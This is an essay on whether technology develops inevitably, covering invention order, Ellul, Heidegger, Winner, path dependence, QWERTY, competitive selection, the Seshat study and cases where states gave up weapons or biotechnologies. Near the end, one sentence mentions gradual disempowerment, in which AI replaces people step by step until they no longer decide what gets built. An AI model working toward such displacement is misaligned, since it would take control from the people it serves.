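Inventions depend on earlier inventions, but a dependency fixes the order only of the inventions it connects. Lens grinding has to come before the telescope, and the generator before practical electric lighting, but these four inventions could still arrive in six different orders. With two independent chains of five inventions each, there are 252 possible orders. Luke Drago makes the same point about weapons in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the founders of Mechanize, arguing that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Drago runs a rival kind of AI company, so both sides have a commercial interest in this dispute.

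The history of isolated societies fits a loose order better than a strict one. In the Near East, people smelted copper more than a thousand years before anyone could write. In Mesoamerica, which includes central Mexico and the Maya lands, people wrote for about a thousand years before they worked metal. The Incas had bronze and ran an empire without writing, keeping records on knotted cords. Some of the resemblances between the Aztecs and the Spanish are also weaker evidence than they seem. For instance, the Spanish got zero from India through Arab scholars, although Indian and Mesoamerican mathematicians did invent it independently.

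Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the technologies that distant civilisations developed independently. Drago answers that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. They had roads on which they could have used wheeled vehicles, including paved Maya causeways up to twelve feet wide, one of them more than sixty miles long.

The usual reply is that carts would have been of little use. Mesoamerica had no horses or oxen to pull them, and much of the land is steep or thickly forested, so porters and canoes often worked better. Drago objects that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only to carry packs. The llama example doesn't help his case much, because llamas lived in the Andes, far from Mexico, and are small animals in a mountainous country where some of the roads had steps.

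His point about wheelbarrows is better, but it doesn't show that Mesoamericans were unusual. Europeans had draught animals, flat land and plenty of loads to move, yet they had carts for more than four thousand years before wheelbarrows became common among them in the later Middle Ages. Terrain and a lack of draught animals also can't explain why Mesoamerica's skilled potters had no potter's wheel.

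Barnett and colleagues could accept the reply about animals, because they say societies converge when they face similar problems and have similar resources. But then the order of invention depends on local conditions as well as prerequisites, so a society can build cities, write books and track the planets without using a cart.

### How long can a possible invention wait?

Barnett and colleagues cite GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2022, as evidence that inventions follow quickly once they are possible. They infer from the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA that enough computing power to train such a model became available only around 2020.

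Other delays were much longer. The scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to an essay by Potter excerpted in (Roughly) Daily. Drago gives older examples. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and machines of similar complexity did not reappear until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

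Scientists who lost touch with one another provide another test of the claim about timing. If the state of knowledge dictated the next discovery, they should have gone on making much the same discoveries. Clancy reports that when the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, the two sides' papers grew less alike in subject with each year of the war, judging by their titles. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years stuck on a problem that nobody he asked in the United States could help with, although Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

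Decisions about money can also change the date. Drago notes that OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no financial return, and he thinks choices like this brought general AI decades closer. The size of that effect is a guess, but people had to decide to develop the chips and pay for the research that made GPT-4 possible, so the two-year gap can't show that its date was fixed.

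A determinist can reply that even a delay of centuries is short in the history of civilisation. Drago objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, since any missing invention might still be made later. The determinist could answer him by stating in advance the date by which an invention should appear. But even a thirty-year delay would make a large difference to people alive now.

### Does an invention have only one workable form?

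Lists of multiple discoveries are poor evidence about the form inventions take, because compiling them requires ignoring differences between designs. Potter counts photography as a multiple invention by Louis Daguerre and Henry Talbot. But Daguerre's process produced a single picture on a metal plate, while Talbot's produced a paper negative from which a photographer could print many copies.

Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* suggests three reasons to expect designs to converge in the end: only a small share of possible technologies may be useful, many routes lead to the same laws of nature, and inventors can survey their options far better than evolution can. Even evolution sometimes converges. Barnett and colleagues point out that vertebrates and cephalopods, such as the octopus, separately evolved eyes that work like cameras. But insects do well with compound eyes, which work differently.

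The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the bicycle the best-known example against the idea that an invention must take one particular form. They argued in 1984 that social groups, rather than technical merit alone, decide which design wins. The leading bicycle of the 1870s was the penny-farthing, whose pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel made it faster. Athletic young men admired it as fast and daring, while many women and older men saw that it could throw its rider over the handlebars. Because these groups disagreed about what a bicycle was for, they could not agree on which design worked best, and manufacturers tried many, including tricycles.

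Pinch and Bijker also describe how opinion of the air-filled tyre changed. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and made fun of the tyre, but they came to value it for speed when riders who used it began to win races. By the late 1890s the low bicycle with a chain drive and air tyres had replaced the penny-farthing.

The bicycle's history is better evidence that people disputed its design for a long time than that the design could have turned out differently. The chain drive let a small wheel go as fast as a large one, air-filled tyres were faster, and bicycles around the world came to look much alike. Still, official rules helped to keep them that way. In 1933 a rider broke the record for distance in one hour on a recumbent, a bicycle ridden leaning back with the legs stretched forward. The following year the sport's governing body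 banned recumbents from its races.

Automatic machine tools are a stronger case, because two workable designs competed and only one got large public backing. The historian David Noble studied how American companies automated metal-cutting after the Second World War. General Electric and other firms developed record-playback, in which a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape. The machine then repeated them to make copies. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the alternative, numerical control, with money from the Air Force, which then bought machines for its contractors. With numerical control, programmers in an office specified the movements as numbers, and the machinist had much less say. Noble argued that managers preferred it partly because it took power away from workers on the shop floor.

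Technical merit explains some of this choice. Numerical control could cut complicated curved aircraft parts that no machinist could reliably make by hand, so record-playback would not have served the Air Force as well. This advantage mattered less to ordinary machine shops, which made simpler parts and for years found numerical control too expensive. Nobody spent as much on developing record-playback, so nobody knows how good it could have become. A similar method later succeeded in robotics, where factory workers taught robots to paint by guiding the robot's arm through the movements.

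## How can technology escape control when nobody intends it?

The managers who preferred numerical control to record-playback knew what they were choosing, but a lot of technical change has results that nobody chose. Millions of people bought cars, and none of them decided that the nearest shop should be too far away to walk to. Several twentieth-century thinkers concluded from such cases that technology had become autonomous, meaning that it changes and reshapes life without anyone effectively directing it. In all the main texts, people do the inventing, buying and building, but none of them controls the result. The arguments don't depend on machines having a will of their own, although the word "autonomous" may suggest it.

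### Does the most efficient method select itself?

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the most sweeping version of the argument in *The Technological Society* (1954). His subject is technique, which he defines as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. An assembly line is technique, but so are an office filing system, a propaganda campaign and Lenin's way of doing politics, because in each case somebody worked out which steps reliably produce the intended result.

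Ellul thought that people don't really choose between techniques. He argued that once engineers have measured two methods, the better one is as obvious as the fact that 4 is larger than 3. The person who adopts it only registers a result, which a machine could do just as well. He thought that only efficiency counts in modern societies, unlike in earlier centuries. The great sword of Swiss soldiers in the 1500s came in at least nine forms, because smiths had their own habits and cared about beauty as well as use.

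Technique also contributes to its own growth, because methods combine and each new one makes several new combinations possible. (Ten methods make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190.) Methods also create problems that require further methods. Ellul's example is the kitchen waste-disposal unit, which polluted rivers with food scraps, so engineers had to find a way to put oxygen back into the water. He concluded that technical progress is irreversible within any one civilisation and tends to grow geometrically.

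Ellul denied that this was fatalism, though much of it reads that way. In a 1964 foreword for American readers, he wrote that "fatalism is not involved" and that he was describing the most probable course of events. He thought a general war or an intervention by God could upset his forecast. So could a decision by enough people to assert their freedom, which would mean the outcome isn't fated.

The weakest step in Ellul's argument is comparing methods to the numbers 3 and 4, because methods rarely differ on only one scale, as the rivalry between numerical control and record-playback showed. Ellul mentions a similar case, the attempts to break up large industrial plants after decades of concentrating them, and replies that people had simply found the old arrangement less efficient from another point of view. But if every choice is efficient from some point of view, no example could disprove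 his claim that efficiency decides, and the theory no longer predicts which method will win.

Ellul made a definite prediction that technical progress would crush capitalism, and it failed. His reason was that capitalist firms sometimes bought the patents on new machines to keep them out of use. Capitalism outlived the Soviet Union, whose supporters had boasted that it did not hold back technical progress.

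At a 1962 conference in Santa Barbara, according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, the publisher Gerard Piel found Ellul's concept of technique too broad, and the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong complained that Ellul had turned technology into a Frankenstein's monster.

### Heidegger and the river as a power supply

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger focuses more on how the world looks to people who live with modern technology than on which methods they adopt. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, whereas a mining company treats the ground as a stock of energy to dig up, store and deliver on demand. The operators of a hydroelectric plant see the Rhine as a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger calls things seen this way "standing-reserve" and the outlook itself "enframing".

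This outlook can extend to people too. Heidegger describes a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now serves the demand for cellulose, which the paper mills need for newspapers and magazines. He also cites talk of "human resources".

Enframing is a way of seeing, not a machine, and nobody invented it. Heidegger describes history as sending people into one way of seeing or another, which his English translator calls "destining". He writes that destining "is never a fate that compels", though it sounds like fate. He rejects both pushing on blindly with technology and rebelling helplessly against it. He thinks people who recognise enframing for what it is have already begun to gain some freedom from it.

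Zimmerman, writing in Palladium in August 2026, makes Heidegger more of a determinist than he was. Zimmerman applies Heidegger's phrase "never a human handiwork" to the logging industry, in which the logger becomes a cog. Heidegger applied it to something much more abstract, how things appear to people in a given age. He also wrote that people never become mere standing-reserve, because they take part in driving technology forward.

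It is hard to think of evidence that would count against enframing. A forest that a company sees as timber fits the idea, but so does a forest that the state preserves, because we can call it scenery on demand for visitors. Heidegger describes an attitude that many people will recognise, but he doesn't help us work out whether a particular country could still give up a particular technology, or what it would lose by doing so.

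### Purposes that change to fit the tools

The American political theorist Langdon Winner took up Ellul's theme but tied it to cases that others could check. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) describes what he calls reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". This reverses the usual picture, in which someone starts with a purpose, picks a tool to serve it and then judges the result by that purpose.

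School tests are one of his examples. American colleges wanted to know how well applicants had learned, but computers could score only pencil marks on a multiple-choice sheet. Pupils and teachers worked out what the tests rewarded and practised that. Although nobody had decided that writing mattered less, an official of the testing organisation eventually warned that teachers wouldn't require writing if the tests didn't.

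Large organisations have a further reason to adapt purposes to means. A company that has spent years and a great deal of money on a complicated system can't easily cope if its customers change their minds. So it tries to plan demand as well as supply, for example by buying up its suppliers and outlets or gaining control of its market. What people want was the original reason for the system, but it becomes another thing for managers to control. In Winner's account, people still run these systems, but their relation to them is no longer the simple one that we imagine between a person and a tool.

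His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought in a snowmobile for fishing trips in the 1960s, and the herders soon adopted it because it let them do the annual roundup in one operation. They no longer needed to stay with the animals through the winter, and the reindeer grew wild. Fewer calves were born, possibly because snowmobile chases strained pregnant females. Because snowmobiles also cost money to buy and run, many families sold their animals and gave up herding. The society had been highly egalitarian, but it soon became clearly unequal.

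The herders had good reason to choose the snowmobile, but they didn't choose the consequences that followed. A single family couldn't simply go back to skis, because once the reindeer had stopped being tame, only a group of herders on snowmobiles could round them up. Each family that switched had helped make herding on skis useless to the others.

In his later book *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner rejects determinism as too strong a word for this, because real choices come up. He prefers "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. People ask whether a new device works, saves time or makes a profit, but seldom ask what kind of life they will have once everyone owns one. He compares this to signing a contract and seeing its terms only afterwards. For example, few people who bought a television meant to use it as a babysitter. Someone who switches off their set still lives among people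 who talk about what was on.

Sleepwalking fairly describes the herders' inattention, but it can't be the whole explanation. A Skolt family that foresaw everything could still have bought a snowmobile, because the other families were going to buy theirs.

### How German chemists came to make petrol from coal

The historian Thomas Hughes gave a more exact account of how a technology becomes hard to redirect. He called it technological momentum and developed it in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry's use of hydrogen at high pressure, a process called hydrogenation.

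In 1913 the chemical company BASF opened a plant that made ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen, using a process developed by Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch. During the First World War the Allied blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives and fertiliser, and BASF built a second, larger plant at Leuna. The military demand ended with the war, but the company still had the plant and the chemists and engineers who knew how to make cheap hydrogen from coal and how to handle high pressures and catalysts.

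They looked for other uses for those skills. In 1923 Matthias Pier made methanol, and within six months Leuna was producing it on an industrial scale. They then turned to petrol. Friedrich Bergius had already found a way to turn coal into oil by treating it with hydrogen, but the petrol was poor. *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) describes how BASF's staff at Leuna fixed the defects in 1925 and 1926 and began commercial development.

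BASF had by then merged into the giant firm IG Farben, which expected oil to become scarce. Instead, drillers found large new fields, the Depression cut demand, and petrol from Leuna cost far more than imported petrol. IG Farben kept going, and in December 1933 it signed a contract with Hitler's government, which wanted a fuel supply that no blockade could cut off. The firm promised to expand production, and the state guaranteed a price that would cover its costs plus a profit. Hughes argued that the firm's commitment to hydrogenation helped draw it into this bargain.

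This momentum consists of ordinary things such as skills, careers, reputations and equipment. Money already spent also matters. Suppose a plant costs 100 million marks to build and 30 million a year to run. Investors should build it only if they expect sales to cover the running costs and repay the 100 million. Once the plant exists, the 100 million is gone whether it runs or not, so sales of 31 million a year justify keeping it open, even though they would not have justified building it.

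The Frailest Thing explains that Hughes meant momentum as a middle position between technological determinism and the view that society shapes technology. In his account, people can shape a young system fairly freely, but as it ages and grows, it increasingly shapes what they do. *Momentum*, an introduction to the idea, adds that some systems also have technical reasons to grow. Electricity companies are more efficient when they serve a wide area where demand peaks at different hours, and this helped to produce grids that cover continents.

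The same introduction states that a large system tends to continue "in the same direction indefinitely", but the German case doesn't support "indefinitely". The hydrogenation works were important enough to keep Germany fighting in the Second World War, according to the Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry*. But after the defeat, the Allies restricted the making of petrol from coal, imported oil was cheap, and West German firms turned several of the plants into ordinary oil refineries. Even in 1933, the project needed a government willing to pay for it, as well as momentum, to survive.

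### Brian Arthur's race between two technologies

Hughes's case involves a powerful company and a dictatorship, but in 1989 the economist Brian Arthur showed that a society can become stuck with one technology without either. His model is the standard example of path dependence, where the outcome depends on early, sometimes accidental events whose effects become hard to reverse.

Two technologies, A and B, compete for users, who arrive one at a time in random order and choose once. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half the reverse. Each adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for everyone who comes later, perhaps because more repair shops can service it or more people know how to use it.

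If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* people have chosen B, then A is worth 8 + 0.5*a* to someone who prefers B, and B is worth 10 + 0.5*b*. So once A leads by more than four adopters (*a* − *b* > 4), even people who prefer B choose A. Each choice adds to A's lead, so nobody in the model ever chooses B again. Likewise, if B gets more than four adopters ahead, everyone chooses B from then on.

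Until then, each new adopter moves the lead up or down by one, as if by a coin toss. One side always reaches a lead of five eventually, after 25 adopters on average. A and B are equally good overall, so the winner depends entirely on which adopters happened to come early.

The model also shows how much it would cost to change course. Suppose a government wants people to choose B and pays them just enough to make up the difference.

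| A's lead | Chance that A wins if nobody intervenes | Payment to someone who prefers A | Payment to someone who prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 70% | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 90% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 100% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 7 | 3 |
| 100 | 100% | 52 | 48 |

The race is open again once A's lead falls back to four. Getting it there would cost the government 22.5 in total if it started when the lead was 10, but 2,520, or 112 times as much, if it waited until the lead was 100. The cost rises steeply as the lead grows, but it always stays finite.

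Arthur's model also explains what Ellul got right. Much as Ellul said, every adopter picks the option with the higher value and has no sensible alternative. But which option that is depends on what earlier adopters picked. An engineer who compared the two technologies after A had won would find A plainly superior, and might not realize that B could have won just as easily.

The losing technology can even be the better one. This can happen if each adopter of B adds 1 to its value instead of 0.5, with the other numbers unchanged. There is a 1 in 32 chance that the first five people all prefer A. If they do, A is worth 10.5 to the next person who prefers B, while B is worth only 10, so everyone from then on chooses A. After a hundred adopters, A is worth about 60, whereas B would have been worth about 110 with the same number.

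Arthur called this outcome lock-in, but he didn't mean that nobody could ever change it. His model excludes several things that real people can do. Adopters can't talk to one another, plan together or wait to see what others do, and B has no owner who would profit from selling it cheaply at the start.

### Is the QWERTY keyboard a mistake?

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known real example in 1985. Christopher Sholes and his partners developed the QWERTY layout for an early typewriter, which Remington began selling in the 1870s. David says they arranged the letters partly to stop the metal typebars from jamming. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a layout he had designed for speed. A wartime US Navy experiment reported that the gains repaid the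 cost of retraining typists within ten days, yet hardly anyone switched.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this story in 1990. They found that the Navy's report compared the two groups of typists in ways that favoured Dvorak's layout. Dvorak was then the Navy's leading expert on such studies and had a financial interest in the result. In 1956 Earle Strong ran another test for the US government and got the opposite result. His typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout, and afterwards they improved less than QWERTY typists who got extra training. Dvorak's supporters have in turn accused Strong of bias. Later research mostly put Dvorak's advantage at a few per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had beaten many rival keyboards in the 1880s and 1890s, some of them in public typing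 contests.

Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguished three kinds of path dependence that people often confuse. Some early accidents do no harm, such as which side of the road a country drives on. Some choices look bad only because people have since learned something. Others are mistakes people could have avoided with what they knew at the time. Only the third kind shows that a market has failed, and they doubted that anyone had found a convincing case of it.

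Liebowitz and Margolis were probably right about QWERTY, which makes it a poor example of technology out of control. If a new layout would save typists only a few per cent, the fact that they keep the old one doesn't show that they couldn't switch. But Liebowitz and Margolis were asking whether anyone had made an avoidable mistake, which is a different question from whether people can give up a technology once they have adopted it. The Skolt herders may have made no mistake, given what they knew, and they still couldn't return to the old way of herding.

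### Early ignorance and late expense

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty these cases share. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. The Skolts could easily have rejected the snowmobile in the winter it arrived, but at that point it was just something a schoolteacher used to go fishing.

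Winner adds a political reason for the delay. Democracies rely on the people who would lose from a change to organise against it, but people can't organise against a loss they don't foresee. By the time they find out, it is too late to stop the change, and they can only ask for compensation.

Difficult changes do happen, though, when somebody can act for everyone at once. Swedes drove on the left, and in a 1955 referendum 83% of voters chose to keep doing so. No driver could safely have changed sides alone. But parliament voted for the change in 1963, and the whole country moved to the right on 3 September 1967. Arthur's adopters could escape in the same way if they had a body that could decide for all of them.

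Sweden also had advantages that other cases lack. One authority governed every road, and driving on the left gave Sweden no competitive advantage over Denmark. Rivalry between states can make a joint decision much harder to reach. A parliament can reverse a technology only while it keeps the power to do so, and a permanent lock-in would require the loss of that power, not just high costs.

### Can people always build something new?

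Zimmerman is more optimistic. He grants that technology has an internal logic and that its branching can send a whole civilisation down one path, but he thinks our fate is still in our own hands "because we can always build new technology". If people become cogs in a machine, he argues, they can build cogs to replace themselves or build a different machine.

Technological momentum need not last for ever, because new inventions often make an old commitment cheap to abandon. Changing a typewriter's layout meant buying another machine, but a computer user can switch to the Dvorak layout in the settings for free.

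This is a weak reply to Ellul, because he expected people to build something new. The waste-disposal unit pollutes the river, so engineers build a treatment plant, which needs power and parts and causes new problems. John Wilkinson, who translated Ellul's book, raised this difficulty in his 1964 introduction. If only a massive technological intervention could change technology's course, he asked, how could anyone be sure it wouldn't be just another technical scheme?

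Winner thought that nobody could really turn television off. It has since lost much of its hold on young people, but they moved to phones instead of gaining free time in the evening. Although phones have no typebars to jam, most English-language phones came with a QWERTY keyboard because buyers already knew it.

Zimmerman also quotes the philosopher Ernst Kapp, who held that people see something of their own being in the tools they make, and takes this as a sign that technology remains ours. Heidegger had warned against this idea, calling it a delusion to suppose that people meet only themselves wherever they look. A herder could have correctly seen human ingenuity in a snowmobile without learning anything about what would happen to the reindeer.

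To answer Ellul properly, we would need a case in which people knowingly gave up the more efficient option and kept to that decision. The ban on recumbent bicycles in cycle racing, which still stands, is a small example. Ellul could reply that a sport can keep such rules because everyone in it has to obey them, but he would then be conceding that efficiency wins where nobody can make and enforce a rule against it, rather than automatically. Zimmerman comes closer to this answer when he writes that people decide which technologies to develop and how far to take them.

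Even then, his "we" groups together people with very different amounts of control over technology. The families who lost their herds weren't able to design a better snowmobile, and most people who live with a technology have never had a say in making it. By saying "always", he also assumes that people will go on deciding what gets built. Gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step, could make that assumption false.

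## Can societies refuse a technology that brings power?

Cycling can keep its ban on recumbents because a single governing body can disqualify anyone who rides one. States have no such body above them, so a state that gives up a weapon may find that its neighbour has built it, and then it has to catch up, find a protector or give way. The strongest modern argument for technological determinism is based on this lack of a central authority.

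In a 2015 article, "On Technological Determinism", Allan Dafoe argued that economic and military competition can push societies to adopt technologies that bring power. He called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. People invent things for many reasons, but some inventions make a society richer or stronger in war. Rulers may adopt such an invention because they see its advantage, or they may copy a successful neighbour. If they do neither, they tend to lose land, trade and people to rivals who did. This last process, competitive selection, works even if nobody wants the result. The elders of a small kingdom may be right that guns will ruin its way of life, but if they refuse guns and their neighbours don't, the neighbours may end up ruling the kingdom.

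Ellul's theory never settled what the winning method had to be efficient at. In Dafoe's version, the methods that win are those that add to military and economic power. That makes the theory easier to test, because it would count against the theory if societies under severe competition kept a method for centuries that greatly reduced their power.

He expects the mechanism to work only when rivals are dangerous and the technology matters for power, and only across whole regions and long periods. Within one country over ten years, taste, accident and politics can decide a great deal, which is why historians of the bicycle and of machine tools found so much choice.

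A society can refuse a technology that brings a small advantage for a long time, but it can refuse one that brings a large advantage only briefly unless its rivals refuse too. Suppose one society refuses a technology and its economy stays the same size, while a rival adopts it and grows by 1% a year. The rival is only 22% larger after twenty years, but it is 2.7 times as large after a century and 12 times as large after 250 years. If the rival grows by 10% a year instead, it is 6.7 times as large after twenty years.

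### A test on 373 societies

If competition has driven history in this way, changes in military technology should come before changes in how large and organised societies are. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Seshat, a databank of facts about past societies, coded for statistical comparison. The sample covered 373 societies in 35 areas between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. The researchers chose the areas from ten world regions, including places in each region where complex societies arose early, late and somewhere in between.

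Turchin and colleagues measured complexity in three ways: a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialised its government was. They compared 17 possible causes that represented rival theories. Some scholars think states grew to manage irrigation or trade. Others think ruling classes built states to protect their position, or that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped strangers to cooperate. The researchers tried every combination of causes, more than 100,000, and checked how well the values of those causes in one century predicted complexity in the next. Their method penalised a combination for each extra cause it used.

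The strongest predictor was the spread of iron weapons and cavalry. The variety and sophistication of military equipment, which they used as a proxy for the intensity of war, also helped predict the outcome, as did productive, long-established farming, but irrigation, markets and money did not. In their equation for size, the arrival of both iron and cavalry adds 0.32 to a society's score in the next century, which is roughly a doubling because each point stands for a tenfold difference. Across Eurasia, empires of more than three million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did.

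Turchin and colleagues also describe cases that show the mechanism more clearly. Several chiefdoms ruled Hawaii when Captain Cook's expedition arrived in 1778. Kamehameha, one of the rulers, united the islands using Western weapons soon after they became available. The Comanches took up horses and became the dominant power on the southern Great Plains in the eighteenth century, but the United States overran them in the nineteenth.

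None of this tests refusal directly, because Seshat records which societies had cavalry but not which ones could have had it and decided against it. The study supports one link in Dafoe's argument, that military technology and rivalry favour large, organised states, but it does not show that nobody could stay out of that rivalry. Many people did stay out for a long time. No large state existed before 1500 in 23% of the regions where farming was common by 500 BCE. Drago, the critic of the Mechanize founders, remarks that societies without states lacked the kind of competition that produces them and coordinated in other ways. He means this as a point against determinism, but it is what we would expect from Dafoe's conditions.

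Turchin extended the argument in a 2025 book, *The Great Holocene Transformation*. According to Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, he argues that competition between societies pushed them to grow and develop more sophisticated institutions. Galor (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, objects that Turchin never measures cooperation itself, only outcomes such as centralised government. Galor also suspects that causation runs partly the other way, because societies that were already good at cooperating were better able to fight and so fought more often.

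Reverse causation is less of a problem for the cavalry result. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas were the first to fight on horseback, so large states can't have caused the invention. A third factor, such as open grassland or busy trade routes, could still have helped both horses and empires to spread.

Galor's complaint about survivors matters more for the question of refusal. The historical record over-represents societies that prevailed. A society that declined a weapon and then vanished would support Dafoe, while one that adopted the weapon and collapsed anyway would count against him. Both left fewer traces than the winners, so nobody knows how the missing cases would change the result.

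Seshat's data have also been disputed. A 2019 study in *Nature* used them to argue that belief in moralising gods came after complex societies. Slingerland and colleagues (2020), in *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, raised serious concerns about how the Seshat team had turned historical evidence into numbers. Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*, responded to criticisms of research assistants' role and of "data pasting". Another group then found that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the study had treated the gaps as evidence that the belief was absent. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, recount that using only the observed data reversed the finding, and the study was retracted in 2021.

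The retraction doesn't refute the 2022 study, which used a standard statistical method to fill gaps in its data and whose main finding doesn't depend on religion. But the study does rely on the same databank. Its pattern also has exceptions, such as the Incas, who built an enormous empire with neither iron nor cavalry. Turchin and colleagues mention that the Incas had llamas to carry supplies, but Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, thinks llamas explain little. *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory* compares Turchin's conclusions with other databases and instead favours an account in which states formed by several routes.

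### Weapons that states gave up, or said they did

The large datasets don't record refusals, so we have to look at individual cases. We can compare them by asking how big the technology's advantage was, whether people had a substitute, how easily others could detect cheating, what happened, and how long that lasted.

Japan is probably the most famous example. Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns there in 1543, and Japanese armies were soon using them by the thousand. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, deliberately turned back to the sword. They gathered gunsmiths in one town, controlled their orders and bought fewer and fewer guns. Perrin took this as proof that a people can choose to go back to an older technology.

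Later historians have rejected much of this story. In 2009, David Howell showed that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against boar and deer. Lords also kept guns in their armouries. The main change was that guns stopped improving, and by 1850 many Japanese gunners still had matchlocks like those of 1600. The shoguns had beaten their rivals at home, and no foreign power seriously threatened the islands until American warships arrived in 1853. Japan then began to buy and copy modern weapons. This fits Dafoe's theory well, because Japan neglected guns while it had nobody to fight and rearmed when a threat appeared.

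Nuclear weapons are a harder case for him. They bring enormous power, yet states with dangerous neighbours have gone without them. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President John F. Kennedy warned that in the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Today nine have them, though in 2004 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency cited estimates that some forty countries had the know-how. Sweden explored building a bomb and stopped. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure, and South Africa built six bombs and took them apart.

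Many of these states had a substitute for their own nuclear weapons, because the United States had promised to defend them. Cheating is also risky, because reactors and enrichment plants are hard to hide and inspectors visit the ones that member states declare under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. These arrangements took decades of diplomacy, so the small number of nuclear-armed states today isn't a result of the technology alone.

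The nuclear record shows that most states can abstain from a powerful weapon, but it doesn't show that humanity as a whole can. The nine nuclear states still have about 12,000 warheads. South Africa disarmed only when its border war was ending and its government expected to lose power. It also takes only one determined builder for a weapon to exist. The United States built the first bomb in secret, before anyone had the chance to negotiate a ban.

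An international ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors to enforce it, did not stop the Soviet Union from developing them in secret. The United States renounced these weapons in 1969, and a treaty that outlawed their development and possession took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty, signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

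This case weakens the argument for treaties that nobody can check, but it doesn't clearly support competitive selection. The Soviet Union got little visible benefit from its germ weapons, because it couldn't threaten anyone with weapons it denied having and it already had nuclear missiles. Giving up germ warfare didn't make the United States fall behind. Other states may have kept to the treaty mostly because they thought such weapons were unreliable, in which case they gave up less than it seems.

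### Clones, edited embryos and mirror bacteria

In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys two decades later, which suggests that human cloning is feasible. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, even though the United States has no federal law against human cloning and the 2005 United Nations declaration on it isn't binding, so law can't be the whole explanation. Most cloned embryos die, many doctors and parents find the idea repellent, and infertile couples have other ways to have children.

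Embryo editing has more to offer, since it could remove a disease from a family line. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly allowed it. No race to edit embryos followed He's announcement, although a simple version of competitive selection would have predicted one.

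The restraint has since come under more pressure. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans for embryo editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman was among its backers. That year, three scientific and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. American law remained an obstacle to the companies in the 2026 budget year, because Congress had again barred the drug regulator from considering trials that involve edited embryos. At the start of 2026, the three children from He's experiments were still the only confirmed births from edited embryos. Parents also have a partial substitute for editing, since clinics can already screen embryos for many inherited diseases and implant the healthy ones.

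Scientists tried to stop mirror life before anyone could build it. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. Their proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that viruses and other natural predators might be unable to attack it, so it could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. They thought that building one was at least a decade away, and they asked laboratories not to try and funders not to support the work. Some of them, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal.

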